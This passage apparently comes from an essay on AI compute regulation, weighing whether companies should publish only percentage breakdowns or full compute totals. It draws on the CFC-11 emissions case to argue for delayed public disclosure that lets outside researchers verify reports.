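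Publishing only percentages protects more of this information, but if a company says that 20% of its compute went to capabilities work, nobody can check that against chip sales or power use without knowing the total. Lifland considers public disclosure desirable but less necessary than verification. For enforcing a cap, he is right, because the regulator can act on confidential data.

The scientists who exposed unreported CFC-11 emissions were not inspectors under the Montreal Protocol, but they could compare their measurements with the totals countries had reported because those totals were public. A compute regulator could allow similar checks by giving auditors the full records immediately and publishing each company's total compute and main uses after perhaps six months. By then the figures would be less useful to rivals, but researchers could still compare them with chip deliveries and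 electricity use.
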